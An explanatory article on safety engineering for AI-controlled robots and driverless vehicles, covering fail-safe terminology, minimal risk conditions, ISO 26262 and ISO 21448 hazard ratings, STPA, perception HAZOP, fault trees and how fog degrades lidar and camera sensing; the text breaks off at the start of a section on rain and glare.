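# Risk assessment for AI-controlled robots and vehicles: environmental interference, emergency stops and hazard mitigation

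## What does it mean for a robot or a driverless vehicle to fail safely?

A robot or driverless vehicle fails safely if it does not put people at unreasonable risk when something goes wrong. Engineers have long tried to achieve this by making a faulty machine stop. Artificial intelligence complicates that approach because the software learns its behaviour from examples and can go wrong in fog or on an unfamiliar street even when every part works. Stopping can also cause harm, because these machines move among people.

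Much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, where regulation has advanced furthest. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them on the road (UN News, 2026).

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a driverless car on a wet street. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres per second. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop. That leaves the car roughly a second and a half before its brakes must take effect.

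*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain as perception, prediction, planning and control. The chain starts with the sensors: cameras record light, while radar and lidar send out radio waves and laser pulses and measure what comes back. A cable can break. Fog can also scatter the laser pulses, and low sun can wash out the camera image, leaving little trace of the woman in the data.

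A perception model, normally a neural network trained on labelled examples, then finds and classifies objects in the data. It may miss her if she looks unlike the pedestrians in those examples. Tandon and colleagues note that training data often include too few people with disabilities, so a model may be more likely to miss a wheelchair user than someone on foot. Engineers call sensor data unlike the training data out-of-distribution input. A model can give a wrong answer on such input with a high confidence score.

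Prediction software estimates where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. If it wrongly predicts that she will wait at the kerb, the car may not slow down, even though it has detected her correctly. The planner uses these estimates to calculate a path and a speed. It may brake too late, or brake hard with a lorry close behind. It may also have no rule for a situation such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

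Finally, the control software turns the plan into commands for the actuators, the components that physically steer, accelerate and brake. An actuator can fail, and even working brakes may not stop the vehicle in time on ice. Errors in earlier stages also affect this one. If the perception model missed the woman, the vehicle will carry out a plan for an empty road, even if the planning software and brakes work perfectly.

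Some newer systems replace several of these stages with one large network. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the same capabilities must still be present implicitly. Engineers then have fewer intermediate results to check. A warehouse robot or a drone needs much the same chain, ending in wheels, legs or rotors.

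### Broken parts, and working parts at their limits

If the car does not brake for the woman, a part may have broken. ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, covers this case. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault (cited in Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*).

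A dead camera has a fault, but a camera that cannot see through fog is still working correctly. Engineers call this kind of limit in a working system a functional insufficiency. The fog is the triggering condition, which turns the limit into dangerous behaviour. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies.

Developers declare an operational design domain (ODD) to keep a system away from its limits. The ODD specifies the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which they designed the system. A robotaxi's ODD might include one city's streets in light rain and exclude snow. This offers limited protection because the weather can change during a trip. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop. One group covers driving failures within the ODD, including hardware faults, software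 errors, power loss, local fog banks, flash ice and extreme temperatures. Another covers events outside the design altogether, including combinations that developers had excluded as too improbable.

Whether a problem is a fault or an insufficiency affects how the car can respond. Simple electronics can detect a dead camera because it sends no data, but a camera in fog keeps sending well-formed images, so the same check would miss the problem. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ties the fallback (what happens when normal driving cannot continue) to either a malfunction that prevents reliable driving or departure from the ODD. A car that works as designed, stays inside its ODD and overlooks a pedestrian in thin mist meets neither condition. No fallback begins unless a runtime monitor, a component that checks the sensors, the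 model or the surroundings during operation, detects the problem.

### Safe states and degrees of failure

A car that does not brake for a pedestrian is a hazard, a possible source of harm. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 26262 counts only injury and damage to health as harm, not damage to property or reputation. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so somebody has to set a threshold for how much risk people will accept.

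Stolte and colleagues use that threshold to define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A system does not have to be stationary to meet this definition. A car driving normally on a clear road should be in a safe state, while a car parked across a railway line is not.

They then classify what a system does after a fault. The system's operability under a combination of faults *f*, written *o(f)*, is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer performs its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. If the system still performs its function, they compare its remaining performance with its nominal performance, the level expected without faults.

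| Term | *o(f)* | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Nominal or better | One of two steering motors fails and the other can do the whole job |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below nominal | An engine in "limp home" mode continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Function ends | A machine shuts down into a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Irrelevant | A car loses all steering at speed |

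In their example of a car with electronic steering, the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two motors, A and B, turn the wheels. When A develops a fault, it applies no torque, so A on its own is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely.

The labels have two restrictions that sales material tends to omit. First, each label holds only for a stated combination of faults. Automotive engineers regularly assume a single fault at a time, and a steering system that still works after losing either motor may stop working if both fail. Second, Stolte and colleagues presuppose that the developers specified the system sufficiently and considered all its technical limits. That assumption excludes the fog problem. A car could be fail-operational against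 every fault on its engineers' list and still drive into a pedestrian whom its perception model did not recognise.

Publications also differ in how they use "fail-operational". Stolte and colleagues found some in which it means only that a system keeps enough function to stop itself.

### Who provides the fallback

How much a vehicle must be able to do after a failure depends on whether a person is ready to take over. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important boundary for the fallback is between Levels 3 and 4.

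Up to Level 2, a human always drives or supervises, and takes over at once when the assistance fails. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), but a person must be ready to respond when it requests help. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the person never responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. At Levels 4 and 5, the automated system must handle the fallback itself. An employee elsewhere may still provide remote assistance, which means advising the vehicle while it drives itself.

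The UN rules of 2026 make a similar distinction between systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user who can resume control, while ADSF-2 features do not.

### The minimal risk condition is not always safe

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) to bring itself to a stop. The goal is a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The maneuver depends on the vehicle and the problem. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, gives the examples of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might halt immediately.

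The term "minimal risk condition" (MRC) implies more safety than its definition requires. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June of that year BSI had changed this to a condition that a vehicle reaches "in order to reduce" the risk. Because a reduced risk can still be unreasonable, Stolte and colleagues conclude that an MRC is not necessarily a safe state. Kröger and Brettin agree, describing it as the least risky state available in the current situation.

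Some documents do not distinguish the MRC from a safe state. Stolte and colleagues found that the draft of ISO 21448 equated them, while a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, distinguished them. The Nevada Administrative Code (2023) defines the MRC for one class of driverless vehicles as a condition in which the vehicle "achieves a reasonably safe state". This definition assumes that a vehicle in the MRC is reasonably safe, which a safety engineer would have to prove.

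Some evidence suggests that the assumption can be wrong. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, run by several of them, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. The result applies only to that situation, though it is an ordinary one.

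A commentator writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argued that if the minimal risk condition (MRC) is whatever stop a system can manage with its remaining abilities, then every system that can stop at all achieves it, and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 disappears. The commentator proposed separating the *attainable* condition from the *expected* one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the state of the driving system.

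If a car stops in a busy lane because its driveshaft has snapped, the attainable and expected conditions are the same, since no driver could have done better. If a car stops in the same lane because a collision with a deer destroyed its sensors, it may have done the best it could, but the stop counts as a failure of the driving system because a working one would have reached the shoulder. The proposal's author concedes that engineers would have to decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the rest of the car.

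The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which claims less than "minimal risk condition" but has the same abbreviation, MRC. They leave fairly open how good the stop must be. According to SAE International's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal on the reporting duties, the text did not require manufacturers to report an MRC reached in an unsafe location, and did not define "unsafe location".

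### Why stopping became the default, and where it goes wrong

A factory press or saw injures people through its motion, so stopping it removes most of the danger. But a car that stops in traffic is still in the path of the vehicles behind it and can block the road. A walking robot needs its motors to balance, so it may fall on somebody if an emergency stop (a command, usually from a person, that halts a machine to avert harm) cuts the motors' power. A drone falls if its rotors stop in flight.

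Machinery standards define stop categories that differ in whether and when the power goes off. Driverless cars still largely follow the older reasoning that less motion should mean fewer collisions. Tandon and colleagues observe that this relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. They cite a 2026 case from Austin, Texas, in which a driverless car hit nobody but reportedly stopped in the roadway near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved the car. Their collection of incidents comes from news reports and public records, so it shows that stops can do harm but not how often they do.

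Anyone who builds or approves such a machine therefore has to find out whether its AI fails under given conditions, and to choose the default stop that does the least harm when it does. These two tasks depend on each other. A car that stops at every doubtful sensor reading will overlook fewer pedestrians but block more roads. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that would judge whether an MRC is acceptable by considering together how often vehicles perform the maneuver, how dangerous their stopping place is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

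## How do engineers find hazards and rate their risk?

Engineers look for hazards on paper long before a vehicle carries passengers. They use methods that start from different questions, so a problem that is obvious in one analysis may not appear in another.

A variation on the earlier example shows the differences. A woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a driverless robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h, this time in thick fog. Every sensor, chip and cable works, but the perception model does not detect her and the car does not brake.

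### ISO 26262: rating a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways in which an electronic fault could make the vehicle misbehave. They combine each one with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) of the chipmaker Qualcomm reproduce in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

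- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure (E) runs from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. It describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability (C) runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

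The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how strictly the manufacturer must develop and check the parts involved. Unintended self-steering can reach level D, while a brake-light failure is typically level B. Below A comes QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. For the highest severity, S3, the levels are:

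| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The rating in the full table follows from the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

To apply this to the robotaxi, engineers have to assume a failure, for example that the main computer crashes and the car cannot brake for pedestrians. A collision at 50 km/h may kill (S3), people cross city streets all the time (E4), and no driver can step in (C3). The total is 10, so the level is D. If the engineers consider the same failure only in dense fog, which is uncommon in that city, exposure falls to E2. The other two ratings stay the same, so the total is 8 and the level is B.

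How often a hazardous condition occurs depends on the place. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that black ice on a bridge is not equally likely in Florida and Manitoba. Neighbouring exposure classes differ by about a factor of ten, so a situation rated E4 is roughly a hundred times as likely as one rated E2. A robotaxi company that expands from a desert city to a foggy port would need to rate its hazards again.

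Exposure also depends on how finely the analysts divide up the situations. A team could make almost any hazard look rare by splitting its situations into narrow cases such as "fog at dawn" and "fog at dusk". To limit this, when several hazards lead to the same safety goal, the goal takes the strictest level among them. "Brake for pedestrians" therefore stays at level D as long as the team also rates the hazard on an ordinary clear day.

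The manufacturer might respond to a Level D rating by installing a second braking computer. That would not help the woman in the fog, because both computers would receive the same incomplete data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour but excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken.

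A model that misses people in fog arguably does have a fault, a design error present in every copy. ISO acknowledges this reading in the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), but keeps that standard separate from ISO 26262 because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 addresses deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, whereas in the fog case the intended function itself is not good enough.

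### ISO 21448: from fog to harm

Engineers who use ISO 21448 trace a chain of events that need not include any fault. For the robotaxi, it runs as follows:

1. Fog is the triggering condition.
2. It exposes a functional insufficiency: the perception model cannot separate a person from the background when the sensor data are weak.
3. The hazardous behaviour is that the car continues at 50 km/h.
4. This becomes a hazardous event because a woman is in the car's path.
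5. The harm is her injuries.

ISO distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. The sensors or software may perform too poorly, or the specification may have a gap. For example, it may not state the visibility below which the car must slow down. Engineers can break the chain of events at several points by adding a radar, retraining the model, lowering the speed limit in fog or keeping the cars in the depot.

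ISO 21448 assigns no integrity level. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), written for the US road safety agency, applies the standard's 2019 predecessor to an imaginary motorway driving system. In that process, a hazardous event, however rare, needs further analysis if it could injure someone and people could not easily avoid it.

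The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a clear day | Area 2: thick fog, once the engineers have identified the problem |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd situation that nobody considered but the car would handle | Area 3: a combination that nobody considered and the car would not handle |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When they discover a dangerous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. Once they have added a countermeasure and shown that it works, the scenario moves to area 1. They do not need to search for scenarios in area 4.

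Becker and colleagues identified four vehicle-level hazards, along with 59 triggering events arising from system limits and 22 from foreseeable misuse by the driver. To prompt ideas, they drew on the variables that US officials use to record fatal crashes. This led them to some problems that a sensor engineer might overlook. For example, a car that follows the vehicle ahead where lane markings are missing could copy a swerving driver. A camera also cannot detect a crosswind or black ice, so they suggested comparing the car's planned path with its actual path. They ran no tests or simulations, and they presented the results as examples rather than a complete list.

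An Austrian team went further into weather. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analysed the emergency braking of a driverless test robot in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*. The robot has four lidars and brakes if an obstacle comes closer than a minimum distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

Here *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the maximum acceleration and *b* the braking deceleration. The formula is cautious because it assumes the robot speeds up until the brakes take effect. With the team's values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²), the distance is 13.9 + 1.0 + 25.2, or about 40 metres. A robotaxi with the same values would have to detect the woman as soon as she stepped off the kerb. If fog cut its detection range to 30 metres, it could hit her even if every part was working.

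The team then rated individual weather conditions. Controllability was always C3 because nobody could take over.

| Triggering condition | Expected effect | Severity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, visibility under 500 m | Lidar detects the obstacle too late, collision | S2 | E1 |
| Heavy rain | Wet road lengthens the braking distance, collision | S2 | E1 |
| Heavy fog, visibility under 200 m | Lidar reports droplets as an object, needless emergency stop | S1 | E2 |

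In this extract, the team expected fog to make the robot brake when nothing was there, which is the opposite of the robotaxi's problem. They listed the missed obstacle under snow. Fog can plausibly cause both errors, so an engineer who copied only the fog entry into a robotaxi analysis would overlook the risk of failing to detect the pedestrian.

The ratings also show why ISO 21448 does not rely on integrity levels. Under the ISO 26262 table, each set would add up to 6 and be classed as QM. The ratings are one team's judgments about a single stationary obstacle on a one-way road, with one weather condition at a time.

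### STPA: unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Its central assumption, explained in Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, is that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the method in four steps. Engineers define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, model who or what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one. For the robotaxi, the loss is a death or injury. The control model includes the driving software, the brakes, the sensors that provide feedback, and the people in the operations centre. "Brake" is one control action, and it can be unsafe in four ways.

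| Unsafe control action | Example in fog | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car does not brake for the woman | The perception model reports an empty road |
| Given wrongly | The car brakes hard on a clear lane with a lorry close behind | The software treats a patch of fog as an object |
| Given too early or too late | The car starts to brake when she is 15 metres away | The software waits for several matching detections before it accepts one |
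| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped | She drops out of the sensor data and the software deletes her |

The late braking in the third row is hard to find with a method that looks for faults, because the sensors, software filter and brakes all work as designed. The filter waits for several detections because single ones are often false alarms. On a clear day this delay matters little, since the car detects people from far away. In fog, the first detection comes late, and the car covers the remaining distance while the filter waits.

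*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) usually attributes such accidents to a wrong process model, the internal picture on which a controller bases its commands. The robotaxi's model wrongly shows an empty street. A remote operator's model could also be wrong, for example if the operator assumes that the car has already slowed down for the fog.

Becker and colleagues analysed their motorway system with STPA and concluded that one analysis could cover both road standards. Engineers would assign scenarios with electronic failures to ISO 26262, and scenarios with system limits or misuse to ISO 21448.

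STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether late braking is a greater risk than needless braking. Its last step, developing scenarios, also depends heavily on which analysts take part, and they will miss a fog scenario if none of them thinks of fog. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step. Thomas, who developed the procedure, reports that it is more repeatable and often reveals previously unknown flaws, but that it has more rules and takes longer to teach.

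### York's guidewords for perception

In the STPA table, "the perception model reports an empty road" is a single cause. Molloy and McDermid (2022) break it down further in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow through a pipe. In their version, the flow is information about the surroundings, which the planning software has to treat as true because it has nothing else to check it against.

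For the woman in the fog, "no" means the system does not detect her. "Other than" means it classifies her as something else, such as a post. "Reverse" means it gets her direction wrong, and "late" means it detects her too late for the car to stop. An added term, "intermittent", describes an object that appears in some images and not in others. For each deviation, engineers record the situation, the consequences and the possible causes, and then write a safety requirement. For "intermittent", they might require the software to keep a pedestrian in memory for a few seconds after it stops detecting her.

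In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to Molloy and McDermid, the vehicle's system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the road. An analyst would need to know that the system discarded this record to see how dangerous the changing classifications were.

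The guidewords also turn up many harmless deviations. For example, a Tesla once misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light, which is dangerous only if the car slows down in front of other traffic. Some guidewords overlap, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The largest gap for the fog case is that the method covers one type of sensor at a time, while fog can impair the camera and the lidar together. Such common causes are left for later work. At publication, trials on a real machine, a small delivery robot in a university building, had only just begun.

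### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers need numbers to rank causes. In a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event at the top and work down to its causes. All the causes below an AND gate must occur together to produce the event above it, while any one cause below an OR gate is enough.

In a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai (2025) built a fault tree for "object detection failure". A camera error and a lidar error had to coincide to cause the failure, but each of the other events, including bad weather, could cause it alone.

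This is too crude for fog, which makes a missed pedestrian more probable without making it certain. Fault trees also normally treat their basic events as independent. Dai therefore converted the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Weather could be sunny, cloudy, rainy or foggy. Weather and occlusion (something blocking the view) both affected the chance of missing an object. Bayes' theorem then allows one to reason backwards from a failure to its circumstances:

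P(weather | failure) = P(failure | weather) × P(weather) / P(failure)

| Factor | Probability before | Probability given a detection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% |
| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% |
| Limits of the sensor-fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% |

Dai describes weather and occlusion as the largest contributors, at 45.76% and 58.72%. The weather figure means that when a detection failure has occurred, the probability that the weather was bad is about 46%, compared with 38% at other times. It does not mean that weather causes 46% of failures, and the two figures add up to more than 100%.

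The same figures imply that a failure is about 1.4 times as probable in adverse weather as in other weather. The ratio is also between 1.4 and 1.5 for occlusion and for the sensor-fusion algorithm. Since the ratios are similar, weather and occlusion rank highest mainly because of the high probabilities assigned to them in the model.

The network is based on limited data from one detection model, PointPillars, and one set of driving recordings, KITTI. Dai filled the gaps with published values and expert judgment. The thesis also limits the system to daytime and clear weather. Engineers can use the network to see how the calculation is done, but not to estimate how often a robotaxi would miss a pedestrian in fog.

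Another case study in the thesis calls for more caution. Dai randomly assigned failure rates, within a fixed total, to 29 possible causes of a collision and found that the perception system contributed most. The way Dai drew the tree probably explains much of that result, since 14 of the 29 causes belonged to perception.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

Engineers can use ISO 21448 to find that fog may cause a perception model to fail, but they cannot fix a trained neural network by correcting a line of code. ISO/PAS 8800, released in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicle parts that contain AI.

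As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and link each one to data requirements, so that they can trace the connection in both directions. They look for gaps in the dataset, test the model alone and inside the larger system, and monitor it in operation. If they change the model, they must approve it again before it returns to the road.

For the robotaxi, a requirement might be to detect pedestrians at 60 metres in fog that limits visibility to 100 metres. The matching data requirement would be to have enough labelled scenes in such fog, including some with people in wheelchairs. If the model failed the test, the developers could check whether those scenes were missing from the data.

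Precise requirements are hard to write. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example for a module that decides whether a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The module must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. The numbers are only a proof of concept, but a real project would have to notice such a conflict.

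### Can a part rated QM still cause harm?

Companies often treat a QM rating as proof that a component has nothing to do with safety, and so leave it out of the ISO 21448 analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues consider this a mistake, especially for AI.

One example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, the ratings are S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which give QM (quality management). According to the analysis, the driver is responsible anyway. Under ISO 21448, severity and controllability are both above zero, so the engineers must examine the remaining risk.

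At that point the paper simply assumes that the risk exceeds the acceptable limit. The example shows that a company could overlook a hazard, but not that the hazard is unacceptable or that such cases are common.

The argument is still sound, because a low rating can result from rare exposure or from expecting the driver to keep control, and neither means that the component works well. The Austrian weather ratings support this, since all three would have been QM. However, ISO 21448 already covers functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms, whatever their integrity level. The argument therefore applies more to companies that stop after the first standard than to the standards themselves.

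The paper's table gives level B to a severe, frequent hazard that is simply controllable (S3, E4, C1). The paper therefore overstates the rule by claiming that ISO 26262 identifies no hazard wherever severity or controllability is at its lowest class above zero.

The problem is probably greatest in cars with a supervising driver, because the driver lowers the controllability rating. Without a driver to take over, the same example would be rated C3 and reach level A. In a robotaxi, the parts at risk of neglect are more likely to be auxiliary, such as a network that estimates visibility. If the network reports clear air in fog, the car will not slow down.

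### ISO 12100: the order of measures for robots

Industrial robots fall under machinery standards. The general standard, ISO 12100, rates risk by similar factors: the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether people can avoid the harm. It also prescribes the order in which designers must apply measures to reduce the risk.

One example is a robot that carries pallets in and out of a cold store, where fog forms whenever warm air comes in through the door. Designers must first try to remove the hazard through the design itself. They could make the robot lighter, round off its edges, or give it a route that people never cross. They could also make it slower, because halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter.

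Designers next add guards and other protective devices, such as a fence or a laser scanner that stops the robot when someone approaches. This step includes the emergency stop, a complementary measure that does not replace the others. Finally, designers provide information, such as warning signs, manuals and training, to deal with the risk that remains.

The order reflects how much has to go right for each measure to work. A worker has to notice and obey a sign, whereas a laser scanner works without the worker's help, though fog may impair it along with the robot's other optical sensors. A slow, light robot does less damage even if the scanner fails and nobody reads the sign. It also moves fewer pallets, so designers are often tempted to rely on sensors instead.

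### No list of triggering conditions is complete

Lower speed also helps against conditions nobody has listed, which matters because most of the methods above depend on people thinking of the right condition in advance.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) note in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the list of scenario factors in ISO 21448 is not exhaustive, and that the standardisation work had produced no concrete method for finding new ones. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to eliminate all unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3).

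Much of the difficulty in finding hazards comes from combinations of conditions. Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables, such as fog, a narrow lane or a pedestrian in dark clothing. Even if each is only present or absent, they form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three. Many of these cannot occur or do not matter, but no team can discuss them all. Software can generate combinations, but according to Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, one such method still depended on experts and can combine only the variables people supply.

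Adee and colleagues propose starting from recorded data instead. Experts draw a Bayesian network of the conditions they already know, and an algorithm learns its probabilities from real driving. A statistical test then selects scenes for the experts to examine for new triggering conditions. The experts add what they find to the network and test it again. Adee and colleagues demonstrated the statistical test on real lidar data. This approach can reveal conditions nobody had thought of, but only if they occur in the recordings and an expert recognises them.

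Given this objection, no team can claim to have considered everything, but a list at least keeps a team from overlooking conditions such as fog. To find conditions that the lists miss, developers rely on driving and simulation. The experts in the US study said that when a road test turns up a new kind of scenario by chance, engineers simulate many variations of it. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 also added a chapter on the period after release, when manufacturers must watch for problems in the field. By then the vehicles are in public use, and manufacturers may first learn of a new triggering condition from a crash.

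## What do fog, rain, snow, cold, glare and noise do to sensors and machines?

Weather affects sensors through well-understood physics, so engineers can study many triggering conditions before they cause a crash. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera and a lidar may barely weaken a radar signal. But the same weather can coat all three sensors with water or ice, weaken the battery and make the ground slippery.

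### Fog in the air

Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility, the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Light fades exponentially in uniform fog, so a visibility of *V* metres corresponds to an attenuation coefficient of

*α* = ln 20 / *V* ≈ 3 / *V*

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on its way to the target and on its way back. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate driving scenes in three densities of fog. To do so, they multiply the clear-air return from a target at distance *R* by

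exp(−2*αR*)

Suppose again that a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi. If visibility is 50 metres, *α* is 0.06 per metre and the exponent is −4.8, so about 0.8% of the clear-air return reaches the lidar. If visibility is 200 metres, about 30% does.

Light from a person crosses the fog only once to reach a camera, so the person's contrast against the background is multiplied by exp(−*αR*), where *α* is the fog's extinction coefficient and *R* is the distance from the camera to the person. Fog also scatters daylight and headlight beams into the lens. This adds a grey haze to the image, and software that brightens the image brightens the haze too.

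| Visibility | *α* (per metre) | Lidar return left at 40 m | Camera contrast left at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 9% | 30% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 30% | 55% |
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 79% | 89% |

The table does not mean that cameras work better than lidars in fog. A lidar needs only an echo that stands out from its electronic noise. At 1% strength, the echo from a reflective road sign may still stand out when the echo from a dark coat does not. At night, a camera image may have little contrast even before fog reduces it.

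Fog weakens the lidar echo from real objects and also creates false returns, because droplets near the sensor reflect some of the pulse. If the droplets' reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar records a point in the fog, closer to the car, instead of the object. A robotaxi can therefore both miss a person and brake for a patch of droplets.

The formula is an approximation that assumes uniform fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) describes lidar recordings in which a fog machine filled only part of the space in front of parked vehicles. Each laser ray lost a different share of its strength, so parts of a vehicle could disappear while others remained. Visibility also describes visible light, but most automotive lidars use infrared light, which droplets of a given size scatter differently. The formula can overstate the loss because some scattered light continues forwards and still reaches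 the target. It also does not account for water that settles on the sensor.

Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a test vehicle with two roof-mounted lidars through heavy fog on a closed track. The attenuation coefficient was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, from which Lee calculated a usable range of 17 to 19 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. The calculated range may be too long, because Lee divides 3.912 by the attenuation coefficient, and that constant is for a 2% contrast threshold rather than the 5% stated in the paper. With the constant for 5%, the range would be about 14 metres.

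*MVDFusion*, a paper on a vehicle detector combining lidar and radar, gives a range of 15 metres for another lidar in much thinner fog, at 0.08 per metre. According to the formula, 9% of the return would survive at that distance, compared with less than 0.1% at Lee's limit. The lidars, targets and definitions of usable range clearly differ, so an engineer cannot calculate a safe speed from visibility alone.

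A pedestrian can be well within the stated visibility and still go undetected. *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* (Ritter, 2025) shows a fog test with pedestrians about 30 metres ahead, next to a car with dazzling headlights. Neither the lidar nor the ordinary camera detected them, but a thermal camera and a gated camera did. A gated camera sends out pulses of light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance should arrive, which excludes most of the light scattered back by nearer droplets. The gated camera came from AI-SEE, the research project Ritter was presenting, so the comparison is not neutral.

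### Rain, glare and water on the lens

Engineers can repeat a test in a fog chamber, but the chambers are short and rarely reproduce what happens to a sensor over a whole wet morning. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an outdoor site that Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran from January 2022 to March 2024. Radars, lidars and cameras faced fixed targets up to 250 metres away while several sets of instruments measured the weather. The paper analyses a few days in detail.

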